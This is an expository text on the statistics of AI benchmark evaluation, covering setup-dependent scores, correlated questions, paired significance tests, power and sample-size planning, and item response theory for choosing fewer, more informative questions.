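A second laboratory rarely reproduces the first one's evaluation setup exactly. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters with different graphics processors. On the 2024 AIME, one model's average score varied by up to 8 points between clusters and another's by up to 6. Some of this variation was probably chance, because these models' scores differ so much between runs that ten-run averages would typically spread over about 4 points even on five identical clusters. But hardware can also affect scores, because processors and their software carry out the same calculation in slightly different ways. A tiny numerical difference can change one word of an answer, which can then change all the text that follows.

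Scores also depend on the software and prompts used. In one comparison of two evaluation packages, one model averaged 26.6% on the AIME in both, while another averaged 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. Each average came from only three runs, so that difference could still be due to chance. Scores fell further and more consistently when the researchers left out the chat format used in a model's training or cut off its answers too early. Repeating the test will not correct the low scores that either mistake produces.

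Agents depend on their surroundings even more, because they install software and run programs as they work. Anthropic measured part of this effect in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system at first treated these amounts as strict limits and shut down any task that exceeded them, even briefly. The company then ran one of its Claude models on the same tasks under six settings, from strict limits to no limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones.

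Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Raising the limits to three times the recommended amounts cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but scores stayed within noise because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits cut failures by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points, because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. The limits therefore affect which approaches succeed. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages and, under tight limits, run out of memory before they write any of the solution, while models that program the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

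The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic recommends being skeptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. It has not rigorously tested the effect on models other than its own.

Sometimes the setup changes which questions are scored. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure issues. If a model solves 70% of 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be from 67% to 71%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would solve.

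The gap can be far larger than any of these. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups in its account of the previous version, which scored 99.9% and 62.7% on the semi-private games. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the standard setup. The adapted runs were also cheaper.

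ARC Prize regards both results as valid because they measure different things. The standard setup compares all models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapted one measures what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. OpenAI had complained before about the standard setup, where its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Decoder attributes the low score to the setup discarding the model's reasoning after every move.

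Comparing one model's adapted score with another's standard score can mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including its own, widely compared GPT-6 Astra's adapted score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's standard score of 7.8%. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores by model, lists GPT-6.2's 100.00% and GPT-5.6's 7.78% in the same column. A confidence interval for the choice of games would not reveal such a difference in setup.

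### New questions from the same authors and from others

Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested models to see whether their published improvements could be reproduced. Many research groups had further trained one of DeepSeek's small R1-Distill models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. Over ten runs in the same setup, the first Open-RS model averaged 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 28.7% for the model it started from. DeepScaleR, another model trained this way, still scored clearly higher, averaging 37.0%.

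The 2025 AIME then provided 30 new questions from the same organization. It was harder for nearly every model, so the useful comparison is between gains on the two exams, not raw scores.

| Model and training | Gain over starting model, 2024 AIME | Gain, 2025 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning) | +8.3 points | +8.0 points |
| FastCuRL (reinforcement learning) | +7.6 | +4.7 |
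| LIMR (reinforcement learning) | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| OpenThinker (worked solutions) | +18.2 | +18.7 |

LIMR's improvement vanished on the new exam. OpenThinker, whose developers trained it on worked solutions from a stronger model, improved equally on the old and new exams. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning often overfitted models to the older exam. FastCuRL, one of their examples, is weak evidence for this, because its gains on the two exams differ by 2.9 points, about one standard error from run-to-run variation alone. LIMR's gains differ by 10.9 points, nearly five such standard errors, so reruns wouldn't close that gap. But the gap is only about three questions on a 30-question exam, and some of it could come from which problems the examiners chose.

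Questions from a different source can overturn a result that a new exam from the same source confirms. OpenThinker2 beat its predecessor, OpenThinker, by 22.5 points on the 2024 AIME and by 15 on the 2025 exam, but scored 8.7 points lower on OlympiadBench, which other researchers assembled. It also scored lower on MATH-500 and on Minerva, another set of quantitative questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that the model did worse on the tests missing from its developers' announcement, and suspect that the choice of training data favored the tests that were included.

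### Questions that share a source

A test loses precision when its questions share a source, such as a passage of text, and it loses more when the results on those questions are more closely correlated.

Suppose every source supplies m questions. Each result has a variance of σ², and any two results from the same source have a correlation of ρ. The sum of the m results then contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so its variance is

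mσ² × [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

For independent questions, the variance would be mσ². The factor in brackets is the design effect. It equals 1 if questions from the same source are no more alike than any others, and m if the model always gets them all right or all wrong. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

The same formula applies to reruns, because K answers to one question also share a source. In Miller's example, ρ is 1/3, the share of the total variance that comes from the choice of questions. Substituting m = K and ρ = 1/3 into the design effect and dividing by K gives (1 + 2/K)/3 again.

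The correlation can also reduce the effective size of an already small test. If the 30 problems in the AIME example came in groups of three with a ρ of 0.5, the design effect would be 2, and the exam would provide only as much information as 15 independent questions. The Wilson interval for a score of 80% would widen from 63–90% to 55–93%.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which take the correlation from the results themselves. For every pair of questions i and j from the same source, the evaluator multiplies the two scores' distances from the average score, s̄, and adds up the products:

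SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum counts each pair in both orders. If a model tends to do well on all the questions about one passage and badly on all those about another, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

Miller calculated simple and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three large tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, a set of reading questions with only three or four per passage. The effect of shared source material therefore varies widely between tests, and the evaluator has to use the results to measure it.

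### Predicting the effect of shared sources

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether earlier results can predict this loss of precision before an evaluation is run. The first trial used GSM-Symbolic, which turns grade-school problems into templates and generates many variants of each. Qiu had a small open mathematics model attempt the problems repeatedly, then simulated 1,000 evaluations for each of four plans. Every plan used 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty, and the plans differed only in how many templates the problems came from.

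| Plan | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the usual 95% interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The usual intervals were about 13.5 points wide under every plan, although the actual spread of the scores more than tripled. With ten templates, the intervals missed the true score about half the time. Averaging 16 attempts at each problem, as Qiu did, could not prevent these misses, because the spread came from which templates were drawn.

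To predict the spread, Qiu estimated ρ from problems based on 15 of the 100 original school questions and checked the result on problems based on the other 85. The estimate was 0.74, so a model mostly gets variants of one template right or wrong together. With ten problems per template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so 100 problems are equivalent to about 13 independent ones.

The measured spread grew by a factor of 3.5, more than the square root of 7.7, which is 2.8. The growth was larger because the 100-template plan used a large share of the available templates, which made its scores unusually steady. After Qiu applied the finite population correction from survey sampling, the predicted factor was 3.49, against a measured 3.52. Both figures are medians over 20 ways of dividing the original questions. Errors in individual predictions ranged from −13% to +16%.

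The result was milder on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. Qiu used the published results of 129 agent systems. Drawing 40 tasks at random gave a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Taking 20 tasks from each of two projects raised it to 9.0, which made the 40 tasks about as informative as 26 random ones. Taking five from each of eight projects was slightly better than drawing at random. The typical ρ was only about 0.03, and much of it came from differences in task difficulty between projects.

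Published results from ten systems predicted the typical increase for the other 119 to within 3% when the tasks came from two or more projects. Results from three systems were nearly as accurate. A team planning to test a new agent on part of SWE-bench could therefore plan its selection of tasks using only published results. The increase for its own agent might still be quite different from the typical one, because ρ varied widely between systems.

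When all 40 tasks came from one project, intervals based on resampling whole projects never contained the true score. With only one project to resample, every resampled test was the same and the intervals had no width. An exam written by a single group has the same problem. Its results can't show how much scores vary between groups of authors, so an evaluator needs questions from another group to measure that.

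Qiu corrects the usual interval by widening it by a factor of the square root of the design effect, using a ρ from earlier data. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on GSM-Symbolic, and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench for the plans that concentrated problems in fewer sources. It worked less well for a score that gives credit if any of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten.

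The GSM-Symbolic results come from one small model, and Qiu cautions that a ρ measured for one model may not suit another. The preliminary study to measure ρ from scratch took 2,560 attempts, compared with 1,600 for one full evaluation, so it is worth doing only if a team will reuse the estimate many times.

A formula can predict the spread correctly even when shared sources didn't cause it. Qiu grouped the problems of MATH-500 by subject and difficulty, though they have no known common sources. Treating each group as a source again predicted the spread fairly well, at 3.1 times the baseline against a measured 2.9. But when every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, the usual interval covered the true score 99% of the time. The extra spread came from some draws containing more hard problems than others, which a test builder can prevent by fixing the mix in advance. Shared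 templates need a different fix, because adding problems from the same templates helps little. In the GSM-Symbolic example, a team limited to 20 templates would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2% if it doubled the number of problems from 100 to 200.

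## How many questions it takes to tell two models apart

In the AIME example, model A solved 24 of the 30 problems and model B solved 27. B's lead of three can arise in several ways. B may have solved everything A did plus three more problems, or it may have solved all six problems A missed but failed three that A solved. The second case is weaker evidence that B is better, because each model beat the other on some problems.

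### Only disagreements count

A paired comparison compares two models' results on each question. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, give no reason to prefer either model. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) therefore treats the number of disagreements, not the number of questions, as the effective sample size.

Let b be the number of questions that only B got right and c the number that only A got right. On a test of n questions, B leads by δ = (b − c)/n, and the models disagree on a fraction d = (b + c)/n. Each question adds 1, −1 or 0 to B's lead, so the average squared contribution is d and the variance is d − δ². The paired standard error is

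SE(paired) = √( (d − δ²) / n )

Miller gives an equivalent formula for readers who have only the two models' standard errors and the correlation r between their scores on individual questions:

SE(paired) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B) )

The more the models find the same questions hard, the higher r is and the smaller the error. Miller recommends publishing r along with the scores, because readers can't calculate it from the totals.

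The usual significance test for paired right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test, from 1947. If two models are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that equally good models would split their disagreements at least as unevenly as these two did. The exact version adds up coin-toss probabilities:

p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) × (1/2)^(b + c), for i from 0 to the smaller of b and c

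Here C(b + c, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the disagreements. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

A result of 27 against 24 on a 30-question exam is not significant, whichever questions each model solved. If B solved everything A did and three more, the questions that only one model solved split 3–0, and p is 0.25. For the other possible splits, 4–1, 5–2 and 6–3, p is higher and rises to 0.51 at 6–3.

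The same lead can be strong or weak evidence depending on how often the models disagree. The table shows some results on a 50-question test. Its last column gives a less strict version of the p-value, explained below.

| Only B right | Only A right | B's lead | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 points | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 points | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 9 | 3 | 12 points | 0.146 | 0.092 |
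| 13 | 7 | 12 points | 0.263 | 0.189 |

### Power and the sample-size formula

A test with too few questions will usually miss a real difference between two models. A test's power is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size if one exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

To be significant, the observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed gaps scatter around the true one, so if the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all tests would miss it. For 80% of them to succeed, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. Setting δ equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for the number of questions gives

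N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

| True gap | Models disagree on 10% of questions | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,920 | 5,880 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 |
| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 230 |

For models that disagree on 20% of questions, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 620 questions and detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,740.

These figures would be higher if the two models were tested on separate sets of questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated the number of questions needed both ways for 40 comparisons from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models. Separate sets typically required 2.15 times as many questions as a shared set. Kotawala also checked the formula for shared sets by repeatedly drawing the recommended number of questions from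 the real results of three pairs of models. The tests detected the gap between the models 80% to 83% of the time, as intended.

Asking the same questions repeatedly can also help, because some disagreements are only run-to-run variation. Miller's planning formula replaces d − δ² with

ω² + σ²(A)/K + σ²(B)/K

where ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the models' chances of success, each σ² is one model's average run-to-run variance, and K is the number of answers per question. In Miller's example, a test of 198 questions can detect a gap of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Even unlimited reruns would only lower this to about 6.6 points.

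### Very small tests need exact methods

For 30 questions and a 20% disagreement rate, the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 20 points. At that rate the models disagree on only six questions, so B must win all six to lead by 20 points. The normal approximation is inaccurate with so few disagreements, and an exact calculation gives a less favorable result.

The exact test can't produce a significant result with fewer than six disagreements, since even a 5–0 split gives a p-value of 0.063. On 30 questions, this means no lead below 20 points can be significant. If B's true lead were 20 points and it won every disagreement, the models would still disagree on fewer than six questions in 43% of such exams, so the power would be only 57%. Power of 80% would require a true lead of about 25 points.

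*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) reports this problem in its own experiments, which used 60 tasks per benchmark to test a controller added to AI agents. Six disagreements out of 60 tasks equal 10 percentage points. If the controller had truly improved 5% of tasks and made none worse, the test would have detected the improvement 7.9% of the time. Detecting that improvement reliably would have taken 157 tasks.

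Bootstrapping doesn't solve the problem. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested how well email agents handled reworded requests and had fewer than 10 disagreements in 20 of its 114 comparisons. It warns that a bootstrap over all the questions is overconfident with so few disagreements. For a 5–0 split on 50 questions, the exact p-value is 0.063, but a bootstrap gives about 0.01 because only about 1 in 200 redrawn tests leaves out all five disagreements.

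The exact test has the opposite fault of being too cautious, so it misses more real differences than it needs to. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five tests across 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. With 10 to 30 pairs, the exact test gave false alarms less than 1% of the time on average, far below the permitted 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the two-sided p-value. (When b and c are equal, it subtracts half that probability from 1.) Its false-alarm rate didn't exceed 5% in any scenario, although no theorem guarantees this.

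They also found that the normal-curve version never had a false-alarm rate above 5.4%, but that rate is an average over tests with many and few disagreements. The normal version calls a 4–0 split significant (p = 0.046), yet two equally good models that disagree on four questions will split 4–0 in favor of one or the other one time in eight. For small AI tests, mid-p is a reasonable default, and the exact test is better where a guaranteed limit on false alarms matters. A tester who chooses between them after seeing both p-values loses the protection against false alarms that either one provides.

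### Leaderboards under a significance test

Kotawala made 40 comparisons among five small models from 2023 and 2024 on four tests. Kotawala calls a gap unresolved if the test has too few questions to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. Eleven of the 40 gaps were unresolved, including all seven gaps of 2 points or less. Every gap above 5 points was resolved.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, Kotawala compared adjacent models in the top ten of the leaderboard's second version. Even with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps were unresolved. The number of questions needed depended heavily on how often the two models disagreed. The second- and third-ranked models were 1.73 points apart and disagreed on 3% of questions, so 778 questions would have been enough to tell them apart. The fifth- and sixth-ranked models had a similar gap of 1.88 points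 but disagreed on 26% of questions, so telling them apart required 5,787.

A gap can be statistically significant and still unresolved, because a resolved gap must be at least 2.80 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. The models ranked eighth and ninth on MMLU-Pro split their disagreements 787 to 684. That gap is significant (p = 0.008) but unresolved, because detecting a gap that size with 80% power would take 13,086 questions. The other three unresolved gaps on MMLU-Pro were not significant.

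Kotawala then used the design effect to account for related results among questions in the same subject, which raised the number of unresolved gaps from four to six. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, but because the lead came mainly from certain subjects, the number of questions needed to tell them apart rose from about 430 to 13,621. This correction is appropriate for a claim about subjects in general, but too severe for one about MMLU-Pro's own 14 subjects, because every version of the test with the same mix would include them all. The number of unresolved gaps also depends on how the questions are grouped. Splitting each subject in half gave five, and grouping questions by difficulty gave nine.

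In May 2026, Kotawala tested four newer models on a random sample of MMLU-Pro questions and excluded any question on which a model returned an error. The remaining 1,350 questions were enough to tell apart two of the three pairs of models ranked next to each other, but not Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 2.8 points apart.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software package for such tests and applies it to nine models from a 2024 comparison on MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so even very large benchmarks can fail to separate closely ranked models.

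This is weaker evidence than Kotawala's, because Chandrahas had only the total scores and had to treat the models as if they had taken separate tests. A paired test would probably have found more of the gaps significant. The result also depends on a correction for making 36 comparisons. Without it, each of the three gaps would have a p-value of roughly 0.02 to 0.03.

Some new benchmark papers include the smallest gap between models that their test can detect. In *PolyRoute*, Khan and K S (2026) test whether models send 322 customer-support messages in 12 languages to the right department. At a stricter 1% threshold, they calculate that the test can separate the top five fine-tuned models only if their scores differ by about 3.6 points, but the largest gap among those models is 2.8. They decline to rank models within a single language, where there are only about 26 messages. With that few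 messages, their formula requires a 34-point gap between two models that disagree on 25% of them, but the gap between such models can't exceed 25 points.

### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

A p-value above 0.05 means that the test did not rule out a tie, but it may not have ruled out a large difference either. If B alone solves six AIME questions and A alone solves three, the 95% interval for B's lead runs from roughly −9 to +29 points, which is far too wide to conclude that the models are equally good.

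Developers often make this mistake when they compress a model to make it cheaper to run and then claim that it performs as well as the original. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 such claims from papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

Models with equal or nearly equal scores can also differ on many questions. In 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, Singh found 145 with identical scores. In 128 of these, the two models got different questions right. Singh also compressed one model by two methods and tested both versions on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their scores differed by 0.58 points, but they disagreed on 17.7% of the problems.

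To support a claim of equivalence, a tester chooses a margin m in advance, such as 2 points, and tests whether the true difference lies between −m and +m. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one for each end of the range. The claim succeeds if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference falls inside the margin. Singh's formula for the number of questions is

N = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d / m²

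For the two compressed models and a 2-point margin, this gives 2,730 questions. The true requirement is higher because both one-sided tests must succeed. Even if the models are exactly equal, 2,730 questions give a power of only 60%. Reaching 80% means replacing 0.84 with 1.28, which raises the number to about 3,780. If the models truly differ a little, even more questions are needed.

### Many comparisons and repeated looks

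A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one comparison. If 20 pairs of equally good models take separate tests, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A leaderboard of ten models contains 45 pairs. Many of these pairs share a model, so the formula isn't exact here, but the chance of at least one false alarm is still far above 5%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 45 comparisons, each p-value must be below 0.0011. The 1.96 in the sample-size formula becomes 3.26, which multiplies the number of questions by about 2.1. Detecting a 5-point gap at a 20% disagreement rate then takes about 1,330 questions instead of 620. If one model is right on every question where only one of the two is right, the result is significant only with at least 11 such questions, up from 6. On a 30-question exam,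 11 questions is a gap of 37 percentage points.

Holm's method, which Chandrahas used, gives the same protection with less loss of power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

Correcting for multiple comparisons matters less when most gaps are large. Khan and K S compared 13 systems in 78 pairs and found 55 differences significant at the 1% level, of which 48 remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. A tester who cares about a single comparison can avoid the correction by naming that comparison in advance and treating the rest as exploratory.

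Checking the results repeatedly as they come in causes a similar problem. Suppose a tester checks for significance after every 100 questions and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. The false-alarm rate is about 8% with two checks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Card, Henderson and colleagues point out in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) that a researcher who keeps collecting data this way can always get a significant result eventually.

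If the tester plans exactly two looks, testing each at 2.5% is enough, but it requires about 21% more questions. A public leaderboard has no planned end, so it needs a method that remains valid however often people look. Kotawala's method works like a series of fair bets on which model will win each disagreement. A gambler starts with $1. If the models are equally good, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so reaching $20 counts as significant whenever it happens. Under Kotawala's betting rule, reaching $20 takes eight straight wins, compared with six wins for significance in a single exact test.

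On MMLU-Pro, this protection required 2.15 times as many questions and left five pairs of models unresolved instead of four. The extra pair had a p-value of 0.00006 in an ordinary test, so the method is stricter than necessary for someone who runs a comparison only once.

### Small tests exaggerate the differences they find

Card and colleagues brought power calculations to language researchers' attention in 2020. They examined GLUE, then a leading set of language tests, and found that its three smallest tests could no longer detect typical improvements. One of these, WNLI, had 147 questions, and the smallest gap it could detect was about 5.3 points. Papers claiming a new record on it reported an average gain of 1.7 points.

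Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In one of their examples, a new model is truly 2 points better than the old one, and the two agree on 90% of questions. A 500-question test has a power of only about 25%. The measured gap reaches significance only when chance has enlarged it, so significant results overstate the true gap by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions, power rises to nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1. If researchers publish only their significant results, the published gains will be too large even if every calculation is correct.

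Most of the papers Card and colleagues examined reported no significance test. Such tests were also rare in the benchmark papers Bean and colleagues reviewed, but those papers came only from leading academic conferences, so the review doesn't show how often companies use significance tests in their announcements. The review's checklist for new benchmarks includes reporting the number of questions and justifying the test's statistical power.

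### A plan for a 50-question test

Suppose a company uses model A and has written 50 new questions to find out whether model B is better at its work. Before seeing any scores, it should decide on:

- the exact versions of both models and a single evaluation setup for both, including how to score crashes and missing answers
- one main comparison, B against A on all 50 questions
- the number of answers per question, here one from each model
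- the statistical test and threshold, here the exact McNemar test at 5%
- when to stop, here after all 50 questions, with no early looks
- the smallest improvement that would justify switching, here 6 points

If the company averages several answers per question, it can use a permutation test instead of McNemar's test, which requires each score to be 0 or 1. The permutation test randomly keeps or flips the sign of the difference between the two models' scores on each question. It repeats this many times and counts how often the overall gap is at least as large as the real one.

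The company should also estimate how often the models will disagree, and results on practice questions can help. Card and colleagues found that, for 144 models submitted to the SQuAD 2.0 reading test, agreement rates on the practice questions closely matched those on the real test.

At a 20% disagreement rate, the company can expect about ten disagreements, which must split at least 9–1 to be significant under the exact test. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should act on a request, calculates that 45 scenarios with ten disagreements can reliably detect only gaps of about 18.5 points or more. For 50 questions, the figure is 17 or 18 points. If B's true lead is 5 points, the test has about a 7% chance of detecting it. Any lead it does detect will be at least 2.4 times the true one, because no lead below 12 points can be significant.

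Results for smaller groups of questions should be reported without significance tests. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, sets rules for this in advance. It reports only intervals for groups of 30 to 40 test pairs, and labels any group of fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample".

Suppose that B alone solves nine questions and A alone solves three. B leads by 12 points, with an exact p-value of 0.146 and a 95% interval from about −1 to +25 points. The company can say that B solved six more of these 50 questions and that the result is promising, but the result doesn't settle which model is better or show that they are equal. If the split had been 11–1, with p = 0.006, the company could conclude that B is better at questions of this kind in this setup, but it should still expect the true lead to be smaller than the observed 20 points.

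After the 9–3 result, the company needs a larger study to decide whether to switch. Early leads tend to be exaggerated, so it should plan for the 6-point improvement it cares about rather than the 12-point lead it observed. At the observed disagreement rate of 24%, detecting a 6-point improvement takes about 515 questions, compared with about 120 for a 12-point one. The disagreement rate comes from only 50 questions and could plausibly be as high as 37%, which would raise the number needed from 515 to about 800. If some questions share sources, the study would need even more.

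The confirming study should use new questions, preferably written by different people, and keep the same main comparison and threshold. Adding the new questions to the original 50 and testing the combined set at the 5% level would test the original data a second time, after B had already scored higher on them. The company can avoid this by running the test on the new questions alone. It can then combine both sets to estimate the size of the lead, as long as it reports the result from the new questions separately.

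## Getting more from few questions with models of difficulty

The sample-size formulas so far treat questions as interchangeable, which is why the company that wanted to detect a 6-point improvement needed about 515 of them. But only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to compare the two. If a company knew in advance which questions were too easy or too hard for both models, it could leave them out and perhaps learn as much from a much smaller test.

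People who write exams for humans have worked on this problem for decades. Their main tool is item response theory (IRT), which uses the results of earlier test-takers to estimate properties of each question, such as its difficulty.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

A common version of IRT gives each model one number and each question two. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

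P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability.

Researchers fit the formula to a table of results with a row for each model and a column for each question, finding the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit the results. To place a new model on the scale, they keep the questions' values fixed and find the θ that best fits the model's answers. If all the questions discriminate equally, this estimate depends only on how many the model got right. Otherwise, right answers to the more discriminating questions count for more.

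The formula also shows how much each question helps to measure a given model. The chance of a right answer changes with ability at a rate of aP(1 − P), and a single answer has a variance of P(1 − P). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives the question's information:

I = a²P(1 − P)

Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. For questions with a discrimination of 1, this gives:

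| Model's ability minus question's difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Information | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 238 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 553 |

A question matched to the model's ability is about five and a half times as informative as one that is three units too easy or too hard.

Questions matched to a model's ability are the most informative even though, as shown earlier, a score's margin of error is widest at 50%, because the score also responds most to ability there. An extra unit of ability raises a model's score from 50% to 73% on matched questions, but only from 95% to 98% on questions three units easier.

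Doubling a question's discrimination makes it four times as informative about a model whose ability matches the question's difficulty. For a model three units above that level, however, the more discriminating question gives only about a fifth as much information as an ordinary one, because the model is almost certain to get it right. The best set of questions therefore depends on the model being tested.

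### Estimating a full score from 100 questions

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used IRT to shrink large benchmarks. They collected the results of 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which includes MMLU's 14,000 questions, and used three-quarters of the models to fit a version of IRT with several kinds of ability. They sorted the MMLU questions into 100 groups with similar fitted values and kept the most typical question from each, weighted by the size of its group. A new model answers only those 100 questions. The fitted formula predicts the model's results on the rest, and the final estimate combines these predictions with the actual answers.

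The average error was about 2 points for models not used in the fitting. Of 99 such models, only one, an extremely weak one, had an error above 4 points. The method did equally well on the newest models in the researchers' data, with an average error of 1.9 points.

The saving is smaller than the drop from 14,000 questions to 100 suggests, because a random sample of 100 is already fairly good. For a model that scores 70% on the full benchmark, the score on such a sample would be off by about 3.7 points on average. Cutting that error to 2 points would take about 330 random questions, so the 100 chosen questions were as accurate as roughly three times as many random ones. An error of 2 points is still too large to rank closely matched models, such as the two in Chandrahas's comparison that were 0.8 points apart on MMLU.

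### Choosing questions during the test

The best questions depend on the model being tested, so a test can choose each question based on the model's earlier answers. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) always begins with the same question. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused question that is most informative at that level. The next question is usually harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one.

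They fitted IRT to the results of 102 models on six benchmarks, then tested 61 to 94 saved copies of each of six other models from different points in training. One measure was how closely a ranking based on a few questions from one benchmark matched the ranking on a different benchmark of the same skill. The table shows how many places apart the two rankings put a model on average, so lower is better.

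| Questions asked | Random questions, ordinary score | Random questions, IRT ability | Adaptive questions, IRT ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Fifty adaptive questions predicted the second ranking slightly better than 500 random ones. With 500 questions, the choice of method hardly mattered for this measure, but adaptive selection still roughly halved how much the results jumped from one saved copy to the next. Scoring random questions with IRT didn't achieve this, and results jumped more with the 100 questions from *tinyBenchmarks* than with 100 random questions.

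The method also avoids faulty questions, because a wrong answer key usually gives a question low discrimination. Hofmann and colleagues found that 100-question tests drawn from MMLU contained an average of 0.75 mislabeled questions with random selection and 0.01 with adaptive selection.

These trials favor adaptive testing because a model in training goes from guessing to competence, and no fixed set of 50 questions suits both stages. Two finished models of similar ability could share one well-matched set, so adapting would probably help less. Giving them different questions would also lose some of the benefit of a paired comparison. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same selection loop to safety tests.

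### Where fitted difficulties fail

IRT assumes that questions that were hard for earlier models will also be hard for new ones. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but solve complicated ones, which a new architecture or new kind of training data might cause. When they tried their method on 40 models specialized in fields such as programming, biology and finance, its errors grew only slightly. Errors grew more for a simpler method that grouped questions by which models had solved them.

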